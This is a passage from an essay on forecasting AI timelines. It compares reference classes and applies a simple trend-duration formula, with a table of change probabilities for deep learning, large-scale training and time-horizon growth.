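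Both comparisons suggest later dates, but neither fits every question. The adoption of electricity is a reasonable guide to how quickly ordinary companies will reorganise around AI, but a poor guide to when AI will automate AI research, because a lab can adopt its own models immediately. The failed predictions are a good reason to distrust an expert's unsupported date. They give less reason to distrust forecasts based on measured trends, which the early predictors did not have.

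Astral Codex Ten suggests a default for people who reject every comparison. If we know only that a trend has lasted t years, the chance that it changes within the next s years is s/(t + s). AI has improved rapidly through larger-scale training for seven years, since about 2019, so the chance of a change within two years is 2/9, or 22%. The forecaster still has to decide when the trend began, even though the formula seems to require no comparison.

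| Trend | Age | Chance of a change within 1 year | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning, since 2012 | 14 years | 7% | 42% |
| Large-scale training, since 2019 | 7 years | 13% | 59% |
| Faster growth in time horizons, since 2024 | About 3 years | 25% | 77% |

The formula also gives no direction, and the last change in the time-horizon trend was a speed-up.

Past long-range forecasts offer only limited help. Modis used an S-curve to forecast the number of American Nobel laureates, and ten years later it was 18% too low, within the error he had allowed. But the Nobel committees award prizes almost every year under much the same rules, which makes their output unusually regular. Accuracy on the 2022 tournament's short-term questions also did not show whose long-range forecasts to trust.

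Forecasters can still use several comparisons and show how much the answer depends on each. They can also ask narrower questions that have more precedents. The 14 years since 2012 provide 14 precedents for a forecast of next year's benchmark scores, but only one complete decade for a ten-year forecast.
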